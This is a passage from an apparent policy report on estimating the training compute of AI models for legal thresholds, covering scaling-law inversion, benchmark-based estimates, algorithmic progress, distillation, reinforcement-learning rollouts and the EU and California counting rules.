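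A more realistic fix is to use the ratios that developers choose. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (Huang, Dwivedi et al., 2026) compiles published weight and token counts for 257 models. For dense models with 1 to 10 billion weights, the median was 1,040 tokens per weight. Using this median would remove most of the systematic error for models of that size, but individual models can still be far from it. The models in the table above are all in this size range, yet Pythia's ratio is 1/25 of the median and Qwen3-8B's is more than four times the median. The median is therefore weak evidence about how long a particular developer trained a model, and even weaker if that developer has a reason to hide it.

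### Why developers train small models for so long

Hoffmann and colleagues asked how to get the best model from a given amount of training compute. A company that expects millions of users also needs compute to run the model, about 2N FLOP for every token it reads or writes. Once a model has processed three times as many tokens in use as it did in training, running it has taken as much compute as training it. A smaller model uses less compute per token, so it can be worth training one on many more tokens than the 20-token rule gives.

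The case for training a smaller model for longer is stronger if the model gets several attempts at each problem, now a common way to improve results on mathematics and code. One forward pass through Chinchilla takes 140 billion FLOP per token. With the same compute, a model with 8 billion weights could make almost nine attempts for each one of Chinchilla's. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, fitted formulas to 106 small models on eight tasks and found that, once they counted the compute for repeated attempts, the best choice was a much smaller model with much longer training. They then trained some models this way, and these beat the ones that followed the Chinchilla rule. All their models had fewer than about a billion weights, so their recommendations for large budgets are extrapolations. But developers had already been moving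 toward smaller models and longer training for years.

Small models can also run on devices that are too small for large ones. Liquid AI reports running its 350-million-weight model on a Raspberry Pi, a computer that costs less than a phone. The model's score on one test of following instructions rose from 18 to 41 after the longer pre-training and a large round of reinforcement learning, with no added weights.

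Honest developers have good commercial reasons to train on a very high number of tokens per weight, so doing so is not suspicious, and a small file is poor evidence of a small training run.

### When the number of weights misleads

Many of the largest recent models use a design called mixture of experts, in which parts of the network have many parallel versions, called experts. Each token passes through only a few experts, so the N in the formula should include only the weights active for that token.

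Qwen3's largest model has 235 billion weights, of which 22 billion are active for each token, because each expert layer uses only 8 of its 128 experts at a time. With the active weights, the formula gives 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP, about half the EU's threshold. With all the weights, it gives 5.1 × 10^25, five times the threshold. An inspector who counted every weight in the file would wrongly conclude that the developer had exceeded the threshold. The ratio of total to active weights is even higher for Trinity Large, which has 400 billion weights and only 13 billion active, according to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026).

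The configuration file that comes with the weights normally specifies the number of active experts, and the inspector needs that file to run the model anyway. A developer could change the setting after training, but the model would probably perform worse with the wrong number of experts, so the inspector could test for such a change.

Other designs use the same weights more than once per token. In a looped transformer, each token passes through the same group of layers several times, and every pass adds arithmetic but no weights. *Hyperloop Transformers* compares looped models of about 135 million weights with an ordinary transformer of 238 million. For the looped models, 6N underestimates the training FLOP per token. The training method can also add compute. Huang and colleagues feed the network's output for one token back into its input for the next, which requires extra forward passes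 in training. This uses 20 to 27% more FLOP per token and adds very few weights.

Counting the weights in the input table, which turns tokens into numbers, by contrast overstates the compute, because looking up a row takes no multiplication. In MiniCPM5-1B, the input and output tables together hold 37% of all the weights. The output table is used in multiplication, so the right N is between the full count and the count without either table. Some small models, including the smallest Qwen3, use one table for both jobs, and all of that table's weights count toward N because the output step multiplies by them.

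The number format changes the size of the file but not the number of weights. A copy of LFM2.5-350M offered by hipfire, a program for running models on AMD chips, uses about 4 bits for most weights. The file is 229 megabytes, about a third of the model's size at two bytes per weight, but the model's training was the same. The format in the file may also differ from the one used in training. Chinchilla's developers used 16-bit numbers for the forward and backward passes and kept a 32-bit copy of the weights for the updates. Epoch AI counts an operation as one FLOP whether it uses 16-bit or 32-bit numbers.

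An inspector who can run the model and read its code can resolve nearly all of these problems with N, but that work does not help the inspector determine D.

### How Epoch AI estimates compute

Epoch AI has estimated the training compute of many models, mostly from public information. Its two main methods show what you need to know to make an estimate.

The first method counts operations. Analysts work out the FLOP in one forward pass from the network's design, multiply by three to include the backward pass, then multiply by the number of training examples and the number of times the developer went through them. For a dense transformer this is the same as 6ND. The inspector can calculate the FLOP in a forward pass from the file and its code, but the number of examples and repeats has to come from the developer.

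The second method, which Epoch AI used for ImageGPT, ignores the network and looks at the machines:

C ≈ number of chips × training time × peak speed of a chip × utilization

Utilization is the share of its peak speed that a chip actually reaches. Epoch AI gives 30 to 50% as typical of large runs, and the examples in its guide range from 25% for GPT-3 to 62% for a Google system. The peak speed depends on the number format as well as the chip. MedBERT's developers reported training the medical language model for one week on one V100, but they did not report the format, which alone could change the compute estimate by a factor of four. The weights file contains none of the quantities on the right-hand side of this equation.

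Epoch AI prefers the first method when it has enough information, because utilization is usually a guess. GPT-4's developer published neither the model's size nor its training data, so Epoch AI's estimate depends on secondhand reports about the hardware and the length of the run. When there isn't enough information for either method, analysts can compare the model's test scores with those of models whose compute they know.

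If a developer declares both the number of training tokens and the chip time, the inspector can check one against the other. Suppose the developer trained a model with 8 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens but declares only 1 trillion, and reports the chip time correctly. If the chips really ran at 40% of their peak speed, the declared tokens would imply a utilization below 3%, and the inspector would have good reason to ask what else the chips were doing. But if the developer also divides the declared chip time by 15, the two figures agree, and the weights file is compatible with both the true account and the false one.

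## Estimating compute from how well the model performs

An inspector can read N, the number of weights, from the weights file, but not D, the number of training tokens. The inspector can also run the model and measure its error, which longer training normally lowers. Researchers have fitted formulas, called scaling laws, that predict a model's error from N and D. The inspector could try to solve such a formula for D, and then calculate the training compute as 6ND.

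### Solving a scaling law for the number of tokens

The error in these formulas is called the loss, L. To measure it, the inspector runs the model on a text and records the probability the model assigned to each token that came next. The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69, and one that gave every correct token 13% would have a loss of about 2.04.

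Hoffmann and colleagues proposed the formula

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because nobody can predict natural text with certainty. A/N^a is the extra loss from having a limited number of weights, and B/D^b is the extra loss from limited training. A and B set the size of these two terms, and the exponents a and b set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. Researchers find the five constants by training many models and looking for the values that best match the results. Solving for D gives

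D = (B / (L − E − A/N^a))^(1/b)

*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) found that Hoffmann and colleagues had published constants that fitted their own experiments poorly, partly because their fitting software had stopped too early. Besiroglu's team recovered 240 of the training runs from a chart, reading each loss from the color of a dot, then refitted the formula and got E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, a = 0.3478, B = 2,085.43 and b = 0.3658. These constants agree with the familiar rule of 20 tokens per weight, whereas the old ones implied about 70.

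For a model with 8 billion weights, the size term is 482.01 / (8 × 10^9)^0.3478 = 0.1733, however long the training. The data term depends on D:

- 5 trillion tokens: 2,085.43 / (5 × 10^12)^0.3658 = 0.0472
- 15 trillion tokens: 2,085.43 / (15 × 10^12)^0.3658 = 0.0316

Adding E and the size term gives losses of 2.0377 and 2.0221. Tripling the training compute from 2.4 × 10^23 to 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP lowers the loss by only 0.0156 and raises the typical probability of the correct token from 13.0% to 13.2%.

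The inspector has to work backwards from this small difference. The table shows what happens if the measured loss of the model trained on 15 trillion tokens is slightly wrong.

| Error in the measured loss | What remains for the data term | Estimated tokens | Estimated training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.032 | 0.0636 | 2.2 trillion | 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP |
| +0.016 | 0.0476 | 4.9 trillion | 2.3 × 10^23 FLOP |
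| None | 0.0316 | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP |
| −0.016 | 0.0156 | 104 trillion | 5.0 × 10^24 FLOP |
| −0.032 | −0.0004 | No solution | No upper limit |

An error of 0.016 makes the estimate three times too low or seven times too high. In the last row, the measured loss is below 1.9905, the lowest the formula allows for a model of this size, even with unlimited data. No value of D fits, so the inspector has no finite upper estimate.

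The method works better for models with shorter training. Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion training tokens, has a data term of 0.075. An error of 0.016 would put the estimate between about 0.8 and 2.7 trillion tokens, within a factor of two of the true figure. But Chinchilla followed the 20-token rule, so an inspector could have estimated its compute from the weight count alone. Inspectors most need another method for small models trained much longer, and this one is less accurate for those models because their data terms are tiny.

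### Uncertainty in the constants

The inspector can make the sampling error in the measured loss as small as necessary by running the model on more text. The formula's constants are a larger source of error. Besiroglu and colleagues give a standard error of 0.03 for E, about as large as the entire data term at 15 trillion tokens. Errors in the five constants partly cancel out when the formula predicts losses like those in the original experiments. But those experiments used at most about 500 billion tokens, so the errors may not cancel as well at 15 trillion, which is thirty times as many.

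The estimate depends heavily on which set of constants is used. With the original ones, a loss of 2.0221 and 8 billion weights give 1.1 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion. Both sets come from the same group of training runs. The original constants fit those runs less well, but Besiroglu and colleagues note that the difference in fit no longer looks striking on a chart once they undo some careless rounding.

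Careful fitting doesn't remove the ambiguity either. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) applied the standard fitting procedure to four published sets of training runs. They looked for other constants that matched the data at least as well, and extended the curves to 300 times the largest compute in each set. The curves' estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 in the best case and 146 in the worst. Some of this difference arose because the standard procedure missed the best fit. But in an artificial example, two curves both within 1% of the best possible fit still differed by a factor of 75.

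The formula is also less accurate outside the range of the data it was fitted to. In four comparisons in *Skaling* (2026), its errors far beyond that range were three to seven times as large as those within it.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) is more favorable. It varied the original analysis in several ways and confirmed the advice on how to divide compute between weights and tokens. But that advice depends on how the model-size and data terms compare, while an inspector needs the value of the data term itself, which is much harder to determine.

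### Why the constants don't fit an unknown model

Even perfectly estimated constants would apply only to the family of models they were fitted to. The model being inspected comes from a different developer and was trained on different text with different methods, and each of these differences changes the constants.

E depends on the text. Computer code is more predictable than poetry, so a model's loss will differ between the two for reasons unrelated to its training compute. The inspector would need test text resembling the training data, which the developer may keep secret.

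The tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, also affects the loss per token. Suppose two models each have a total loss of 500 over the same passage, but one model's tokenizer cuts it into 250 tokens and the other's cuts it into 200. The first model's loss is 2.0 per token and the second's is 2.5, although they predict the passage equally well. The inspector can correct for this by measuring loss per character, but would then need constants fitted to that measure.

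In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found that the avoidable part of the loss falls with compute with an exponent of 0.093. Another group using the same tokenizer and slightly different data got 0.092 to 0.106, while Hoffmann and colleagues, using a different tokenizer and different data, got 0.154. Halving the avoidable loss takes about 90 times as much compute if the exponent is 0.154 and about 1,700 times as much if it is 0.093.

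The same study compared transformers with LSTMs, an older type of network. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. An inspector therefore can't correct for architecture with a single multiplier, because the right multiplier depends on the amount of compute, which is what the inspector is trying to estimate.

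Better data may save more compute than better architecture. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Patel and Han describe training small models with every combination of seven model designs and seven public datasets from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 FLOP, the newest dataset reduced the compute needed for a given score on a set of easy tests by a factor of 12, while the newest design and training settings reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The gain from data may be smaller for large models, which have more capacity for low-quality text. Patel and Han had to compare their models by test scores because losses are not comparable between models trained on different datasets, an obstacle an inspector also faces.

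The formula is even less suitable for models that have undergone post-training, because its constants come from pre-training runs. Reinforcement learning trains a model to succeed at tasks rather than to predict text, so it can use a great deal of compute without lowering the loss.

### Using test scores instead

Test scores avoid the problem with tokenizers, and they measure something closer to what regulators care about. Above 10^24 FLOP, scores on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science questions, rose by about 12 percentage points for every tenfold increase in compute, according to Denain's *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*. Below 10^24 FLOP, most models did little better than guessing. Newer models tended to score above this trend.

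A single test is useful only for models that find it neither trivial nor impossible. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 tests taken by 179 models into one scale. They related a model's ability S to its training compute C by

S = k × ln C + q

Here k is how much ability rises with compute, and q is the quality of the developer's methods and data. If two models have the same q, the ratio of their compute is e^((difference in S) / k). Ho and colleagues estimated k from three families of Llama models, each family trained with a single recipe, and got an average of 0.168.

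On their scale, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5, at its high setting, scores 2.65. If q were the same for both, GPT-5 would have needed e^(0.56/0.168), or 28 times as much compute as GPT-4.5. But Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists an analysis from September 2025 concluding that GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI had used a smaller model and put more effort into post-training. An inspector who assumed equal q would rank the two models' compute in the wrong order, because q had changed between them.

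### Algorithmic progress

Researchers call improvements in q over time algorithmic progress, though better data accounts for part of them. They usually measure it as the fall in the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of ability. Since they can rarely observe it directly, they estimate it as the growth in ability that compute doesn't explain, as *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out. Economists measure technical progress in a similar way, as the growth that labor and capital don't explain. The inspector's problem is therefore circular, because estimating an unknown compute total requires q, which researchers need known totals to estimate.

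The standard historical estimate of how fast training has become more efficient comes from a 2024 study by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, which covered 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the study found that the pre-training compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), a little under a threefold reduction each year. Later estimates vary widely.

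| Estimate | Evidence | Yearly fall in compute for a fixed ability |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2025 | Small experiments extrapolated to the budgets of 2023 | About 2× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | The combined scale of 38 tests | 6×, with a range of 1× to 50× |
| MIRI, 2025 | The most compute-efficient models of 2023–2025 | 16× to 60× |
| Epoch AI, February 2026 | A judgment based on earlier estimates | 10×, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50× |
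| Dwarkesh Podcast, September 2026 | Small experiments with public designs and data | 1.57× |

The highest figures are from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organization. For each level of ability, the study fits a line through the models that set a new record for the least compute needed to reach it. The median line shows the compute needed falling 16× a year, and a weighted average gives 60×. The estimate includes post-training, which most earlier work left out. But Anson Ho warns in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) that such lines often rest on a handful of models. Ho, who led the 2024 study, now thinks about 10× a year is more likely.

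The two lowest figures come from controlled experiments, which separate cause from coincidence better than comparisons of published models do. But these experiments leave out much of what the leading developers do, including post-training, private data and methods that only help at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues argue that much of the measured progress came from such methods. They could account for gains of less than 100-fold at small scale, but extrapolating to the compute budgets of 2023 gives 3,360-fold, mostly from the move from LSTMs to transformers. The measured rate also depends on the baseline. In one of their examples, the same series of models improves by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs and not at all when compared with ordinary transformers.

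The range of estimates for how fast the compute needed to reach a given score falls matters more to an inspector than the best guess. Suppose the inspector's comparison models are two years old and a new model matches their scores. If the compute needed falls twofold a year, the comparison overstates the new model's compute by a factor of 4. If it falls tenfold a year, the factor is 100. The error would make an honest developer with efficient methods appear to have underreported its compute.

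Comparing a model with recent ones improves the estimate, but even at the same time, different developers can use very different amounts of compute to reach similar performance. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with around a fifth of the training compute, according to Epoch AI.

### Gains from reasoning training

OpenAI's o1 was the first "reasoning model", trained to work through a problem step by step before answering. In a 2025 article written with members of Google DeepMind's policy team, Epoch AI compared o1 at its high setting with GPT-4o, which it believes was the starting point for o1. GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond and 50% on a set of hard school mathematics problems, while o1 scored 77% and 95%. The additional training probably took less than 10% of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o.

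An inspector who assumed that GPT-4o and o1 followed the same trend would greatly overestimate o1's training compute. At 12 points per tenfold increase in compute, o1's 29-point gain corresponds to about 260 times as much compute. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) instead used a curve fitted to OpenAI's own models, and found that GPT-4o would have needed roughly 9 times as much pre-training to match o1. The choice of trend changes the estimate by a factor of almost 30, and both estimates are far above the actual increase, which was probably less than a tenth.

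Part of the gain came from running the model for longer. Epoch AI looked at Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can answer with or without extended thinking, and attributed about half of its gain over its predecessor to training and half to the extra thinking. This split assumes that the two models differ mainly in reasoning training. Even if the split is wrong, an inspector has to choose how long to let a model think, and the same weights will score differently depending on that choice. More generally, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that developers can now raise a model's abilities after its training has finished.

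Developers have greatly scaled up reasoning training since o1, so the o1 comparison doesn't show that such training always takes little compute. Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, built Composer 1.5 by doing 20 times as much reinforcement learning as before on the same pre-trained model. Post-training used more compute than pre-training, according to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026). For a later model, Composer 2.5, Cursor reports that 85% of the compute went into further training and reinforcement learning on top of an open model. Even if a scaling law gave the exact compute for that open model, the total for Composer 2.5 would be almost seven times as high.

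The best share of compute for reinforcement learning also rose with the total budget, from 5% to 32%, in experiments with a tiny model of 20 million weights reported in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026). This may not hold for large models, but it suggests that an inspector could not use a standard percentage to estimate the missing reinforcement learning compute.

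### Catching an implausibly low declaration

Performance is more useful for testing a developer's declaration than for estimating compute without one. In the earlier example, a developer trains a model with 8 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens but declares 1 trillion. With the refitted constants, the declared run should have a loss of 2.0755, but the inspector would measure 2.0221. The difference of 0.053 is more than three times the measurement error that made the earlier estimate so unstable.

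To prove from the model's performance that the declaration is false, the inspector would have to rule out better methods as the explanation. The declaration understates the compute by a factor of 15, but two and a half years of progress in methods, at the historical rate of threefold a year, could produce about the same advantage.

A comparison with recent models of known compute would be stronger evidence. If a developer declares a hundredth of the compute that any other developer has needed for the same scores, it has either made a remarkable discovery or left something out, such as training on the outputs of a larger model. Either would justify a demand for records. But the comparison can't be very sensitive. An inspector who treated a fivefold gap as suspicious would have suspected GPT-5 when comparing it with Grok 4. A developer that used 3 × 10^26 FLOP could probably understate it by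 a little over threefold, enough to fall below California's threshold, without being noticed.

A weak model is poor evidence that a developer used little compute. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b does much better than GPT-3 on a broad test of academic knowledge, although Epoch AI estimates that both took the same amount of compute to train. An inspector who calibrated on newer models would therefore underestimate the compute used for GPT-3. A developer who expects the test could also make the model perform worse on purpose. Raising the loss by only a few hundredths would hide the fifteenfold understatement in the example, and a short period of extra training could probably do that without making the model noticeably less useful.

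### Measuring ability instead

If a rule is meant to find powerful models, the regulator could test what a model can do instead of estimating its training compute. The EU's compute threshold is already a stand-in for ability. An inspector who shows that a model can help someone build a weapon has found the danger directly, regardless of how much compute was used to train it.

Algorithmic progress strengthens this argument because more efficient training makes models below a fixed compute threshold more capable, so regulators have to keep lowering it. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that compute limits would eventually stop working if developers could train dangerous models on small, unmonitored clusters. A threshold based on ability would not need to be lowered, though regulators would have to keep replacing tests that had become too easy.

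Ability is harder to define than a number of operations. On the combined index that Epoch AI published in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra ranked first overall and in mathematics but behind Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering. A regulator would have to decide which abilities matter, how much thinking time to allow, and which tools the model can use. The 2025 article by Epoch AI and the DeepMind team gives the example of OpenAI's o3, which did much better when it could use tools, without any extra training. A poor result may mean only that the testers didn't find the best way to use the model.

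A developer can also estimate compute before a run starts, but nobody can test a model's abilities until the model exists, at least as a checkpoint. If a treaty caps the compute itself, perhaps to slow a race between states, test scores don't show whether a state has complied.

Like Heim, Epoch AI and its co-authors would keep compute as a first filter. They would then judge the models it selects by testing their abilities. They say one advantage of compute is that auditors can check it after training, though auditors would need records or other evidence from the run as well as the finished model.

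## Compute spent outside the final training run

Even an auditor with complete records must decide which computations count toward a model's training compute. Developers use large models to write training text for smaller ones, generate huge numbers of trial answers, and abandon many experiments. According to Epoch AI, pre-training took 90 to 99% of training compute when the EU drafted the AI Act, so counting or excluding the rest made little difference. Today the choice can put the same model above or below a legal threshold, and nothing in its weights can show which total is right.

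### The counting rules

The most detailed legal rules for counting training compute are in an annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*, published on 18 July 2025. The annex defines training compute differently for the two EU thresholds, so the same model can have two correct totals. For the lower threshold, which helps decide whether a model is general-purpose, providers count only compute "directly contributing to parameter updates in the model". For the higher one, which concerns systemic risk, they should "account for all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities".

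The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. Providers may use any estimation method they judge accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. A provider could therefore honestly report 9 × 10^24 FLOP when the true total was 1.17 × 10^25, which is above the higher threshold.

The 2025 guidelines still seem to be current. *EU AI Act News* (2026), an update from the law firm Mayer Brown, gives two different 2026 dates for guidelines on general-purpose models, but the content it describes matches the 2025 text, so the dates are probably a mistake.

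California's SB 53 covers this compute in one sentence, which requires the total to include "computing for the original training run and for any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning", according to the copy of the statute on Counsel Stack, a legal research site. The total must also include "other material modifications", according to *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a summary by the law firm Orrick. Everything on this list changes the model's weights. The sentence neither includes nor excludes compute spent on preparing data or training other models, so a court might have to decide what counts as part of "the original training run".

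Epoch AI's database has no legal force, but much research on compute thresholds relies on its estimates. Epoch AI counts pre-training compute, including that of any existing model used as a component, and records fine-tuning compute in a separate column. Its 2025 article with the DeepMind team instead describes the estimate as the sum of pre-training and post-training compute, excluding supporting work such as generating data.

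The table applies the three sets of rules to the main disputed cases. "Not listed" means that SB 53's sentence doesn't mention the activity.

| Compute spent on | European Commission, cumulative total | SB 53 | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a teacher model | No | Not listed | No |
| Generating training data | Yes, unless the data is public | Not listed | No |
| Attempts in reinforcement learning | Yes | Yes | Yes, as post-training |
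| Training a reward model | No | Not listed | No |
| Failed experiments | No | Not listed | No |
| Earlier training of reused weights | Yes | Yes, as the original run | Yes |

### Learning from a larger model

In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". The student usually learns from all the probabilities that the teacher assigns to the possible next tokens, which contain more information than the one token that came next. The developer spends compute on training the teacher, running it on the student's training text, and training the student. Only the last step adjusts the weights in the student's file. The teacher influences those weights, but the file need not include any of the teacher's own.

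DistilBERT, an early example of a distilled model, is a smaller version of the language model BERT. According to Epoch AI, it kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 40% fewer weights, and training it took 3% of the compute used to train BERT.

The teacher's forward passes also take compute. If BERT has N weights, training the student takes about 6 × 0.6N, or 3.6N FLOP per token, and running BERT on the same token takes 2N. That adds 56% to the student's 3 units, or about 1.7 units, assuming that the published 3% doesn't already include it. The possible totals are then:

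- 3 units for the student's own training
- 4.7 units with the teacher's forward passes
- 104.7 units with the teacher's training as well

The largest total is 35 times the smallest, even though all the inputs are known. This gap is bigger than Epoch AI allows for even in its most speculative estimates.

The Commission's guidelines exempt "compute used to train parent model(s) used in distillation". They don't mention the teacher's forward passes, but the general rule about compute that contributed to capabilities seems to include them, which would make the EU total 4.7 units.

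Leaving out the teacher's training has a practical justification. Meta used one large model, Behemoth, to train both the small and the mid-sized Llama 4 models. Counting all of Behemoth's training toward each would count the same work twice, and dividing it between them would make a model's total fall whenever Meta trained another student. But with the exemption, a student can gain much of a very large model's ability while its official total stays small.

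Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, give DeepSeek-V3 as an example of misleadingly narrow accounting. DeepSeek reported direct costs of less than $6 million, which left out the cost of training DeepSeek-R1, V3's teacher model. The criticism is fair, but adding the two models' full totals would count V3's pre-training twice, because DeepSeek built R1 on the pre-trained version of V3.

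### Generated training data

A model can also write text for another model to train on. Epoch AI estimates that generating such text for phi-4, a small model trained on an unusually large share of it, took about 25% of the pre-training compute budget. Generated text affects the weights in the same way as any other training text, and text that the developer generated but rejected doesn't affect them at all.

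The European Commission also counts the compute used to generate text that is later rejected. In its example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, and the compute for all 100 counts because the developer needed all of them to find those 10. But the provider may leave out the compute for generated data that is publicly accessible, since that data may be impossible to distinguish from other public data.

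A developer may not know how much compute it took to generate its training data. Much of the generated text in phi-4's training data came from GPT-4o, another company's model, and customers of such a model don't see how many operations each answer takes. Casper and colleagues suggest estimating the compute from what is known about the system and the market price of compute.

The developers of Kimi K2, an open Chinese model, used models to create practice environments for post-training, with tools, tasks and scoring rules. Other developers use models to rate and filter their data. The Commission's general rule seems to cover this work, but the annex has no example of it.

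### Attempts in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model writes many attempts, often called rollouts, at each task, and a program or another model scores them. For a model with N active weights, writing an attempt takes about 2N FLOP per token, and training on it takes about 6N more.

Suppose the model writes G tokens of attempts and the developer trains on a share s of them. The compute is roughly

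C ≈ 2NG + 6NsG

If the developer trains on a quarter of the attempts, s is 0.25 and the total is 3.5NG. More than half of that, 2NG, goes into generating attempts, three quarters of which never affect the weights. Even the attempts the developer keeps may not change the weights, because some methods learn by comparing attempts at the same task and have nothing to reinforce if all of them fail equally.

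These attempts are generated data, so the EU's cumulative definition counts even the discarded ones. SB 53 explicitly lists reinforcement learning, which is most naturally read as including the attempts. It is less clear whether they count toward the lower EU threshold, because a provider could argue that only the 6NsG part directly contributes to updating the weights.

According to Epoch AI, reinforcement learning for DeepSeek's R1-Zero took about a fifth as much compute as pre-training the base model, and raised the model's score on a mathematics competition from 10% to 71%. If a base model had taken 9 × 10^24 FLOP, another fifth would bring the total to 1.08 × 10^25 FLOP, over the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

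Developers often also train a reward model, a separate network that scores the attempts. The Commission exempts the compute used to train it but does not explicitly exempt the compute used to run it. The exempt work can be very important. OpenAI researchers partly credited their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad to reward models and a "universal verifier", which checks answers. None of the verifier's weights have to appear in the file of the model it helped to train.

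### Abandoned runs and experiments

Before a large run, developers train many smaller models to choose the settings and the mix of data. If the large run goes wrong, the developer may return to an earlier checkpoint and continue from there. The final weights then contain nothing from the abandoned part, though it also used chips and electricity.

The European Commission does not require providers to count compute that improves a model "only through lessons learnt by humans". This covers research that leads to better training methods, and failed data-generation experiments whose results the developer discards. Providers can also leave out compute used for tests that only measure the model.

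A failed experiment is hard to distinguish from a rejected sample. Suppose a developer trains five full versions of a model, at 3 × 10^24 FLOP each, and releases the best one. If the other four are treated like the 90 rejected samples in the Commission's example, the total is 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, above the systemic-risk threshold. If they are treated like failed experiments, the total is 3 × 10^24 FLOP, well below it. The guidelines give no example of this kind, and the released file is the same under both interpretations.

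### Pruned and merged models

Pruning makes a trained model smaller by removing the weights that matter least, usually followed by a short period of retraining. Suppose a developer trains a model with 16 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens, which takes 9.6 × 10^23 FLOP. The developer then removes half the weights and trains the rest on another 100 billion tokens, which takes 4.8 × 10^21 FLOP, only 0.5% of the total. Even an inspector who knew the exact number of tokens would calculate 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP from the 8 billion weights in the file, half the true figure, because the model was twice as large for most of its training.

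Under the guidelines, a model that incorporates existing weights must count the compute used to train them, so the pruned model's total includes the full 9.6 × 10^23. If the developer had instead started an 8-billion-weight student from random values and trained it to imitate the large model, the large model's training would be exempt. The official totals for the two small models could therefore differ enormously even if they performed equally well.

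Merging combines several models of the same design, in the simplest case by averaging their weights. If a weight is 0.50 in one model and 0.54 in another, it becomes 0.52 in the merged model, and the merged file is no larger than either original. The Commission counts the training of all the models that went into the merger, but they often share a base model, which should be counted only once. Suppose two fine-tuned versions of a model that took 8 × 10^24 FLOP are merged, each after another 1.5 × 10^24 of training. The correct total is 1.1 × 10^25, while adding the two versions' totals would count the base twice and give 1.9 × 10^25. An auditor therefore needs to know whether the merged models share a base.

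### Continuing someone else's model

Under the guidelines, a model's lifecycle starts with its large pre-training run, and anything its provider later does to it, even after release, counts as further development of the same model. Providers must keep a running total of the compute used, which can cross a threshold when the model is already on the market.

According to the European Commission, another company that trains the model further becomes the provider of the modified version only if it uses more than a third of the original's training compute, though this test is indicative. If the company can neither find out nor estimate the original total, it compares its own compute with a third of the relevant threshold instead. That is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original model has systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP if it doesn't.

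A model might take 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train and then receive another 2 × 10^24 of training. If one company did both, the total is 1.1 × 10^25 and the company must notify the Commission. If a second company did the extra training, it used 22% of the original compute, so it is not a provider by this test, and the first company's total is still 9 × 10^24. The weights could be identical in both cases. The Commission can still designate a model as having systemic risk because of its capabilities or impact.

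Cursor's Composer 2.5 would pass the one-third test, because its further training took more than five times as much compute as training the open model it was built on.

SB 53 applies to a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet its threshold, according to Counsel Stack. A company that slightly modifies someone else's frontier model probably doesn't qualify. California's governor vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024. That bill would have set a fixed threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations for fine-tuning a model it already covered, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

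### Adding up the stages

Developers already divide training into stages, each starting from the weights the previous stage produced. If a limit of 10^26 FLOP applied to each computing job separately, three stages of 4 × 10^25 FLOP would all fall below it, even though training the finished model took 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP in total. An accurate log of the last stage would cover only a third of that compute.

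*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) uses the term "compute structuring" for splitting or altering work to avoid regulation. The name comes from finance, where people sometimes break up a large payment to avoid reporting requirements. To account for such splitting, a limit has to be cumulative, with each stage's total including the compute already used to produce the weights it inherits. The AI Act and SB 53 both define their thresholds this way.

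A cumulative rule is useful only if the inspector can connect the stages. Seferis and Fist would use cloud companies' records to do this. They assume that fewer than ten companies can host the largest training runs, that these companies verify their customers' identities, and that they report large jobs to one another or to a central body. Under these assumptions, they conclude that detection is probably feasible.

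Only part of the reporting system exists, and Seferis and Fist expect the main difficulty to be getting countries to coordinate. Their approach also depends on a cloud company independent of the developer, because a developer that owns its data centres would be reporting on itself.

### How much to count

*Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, discusses the need for standard methods of measuring training compute. There is no agreement yet on how much a standard should include.

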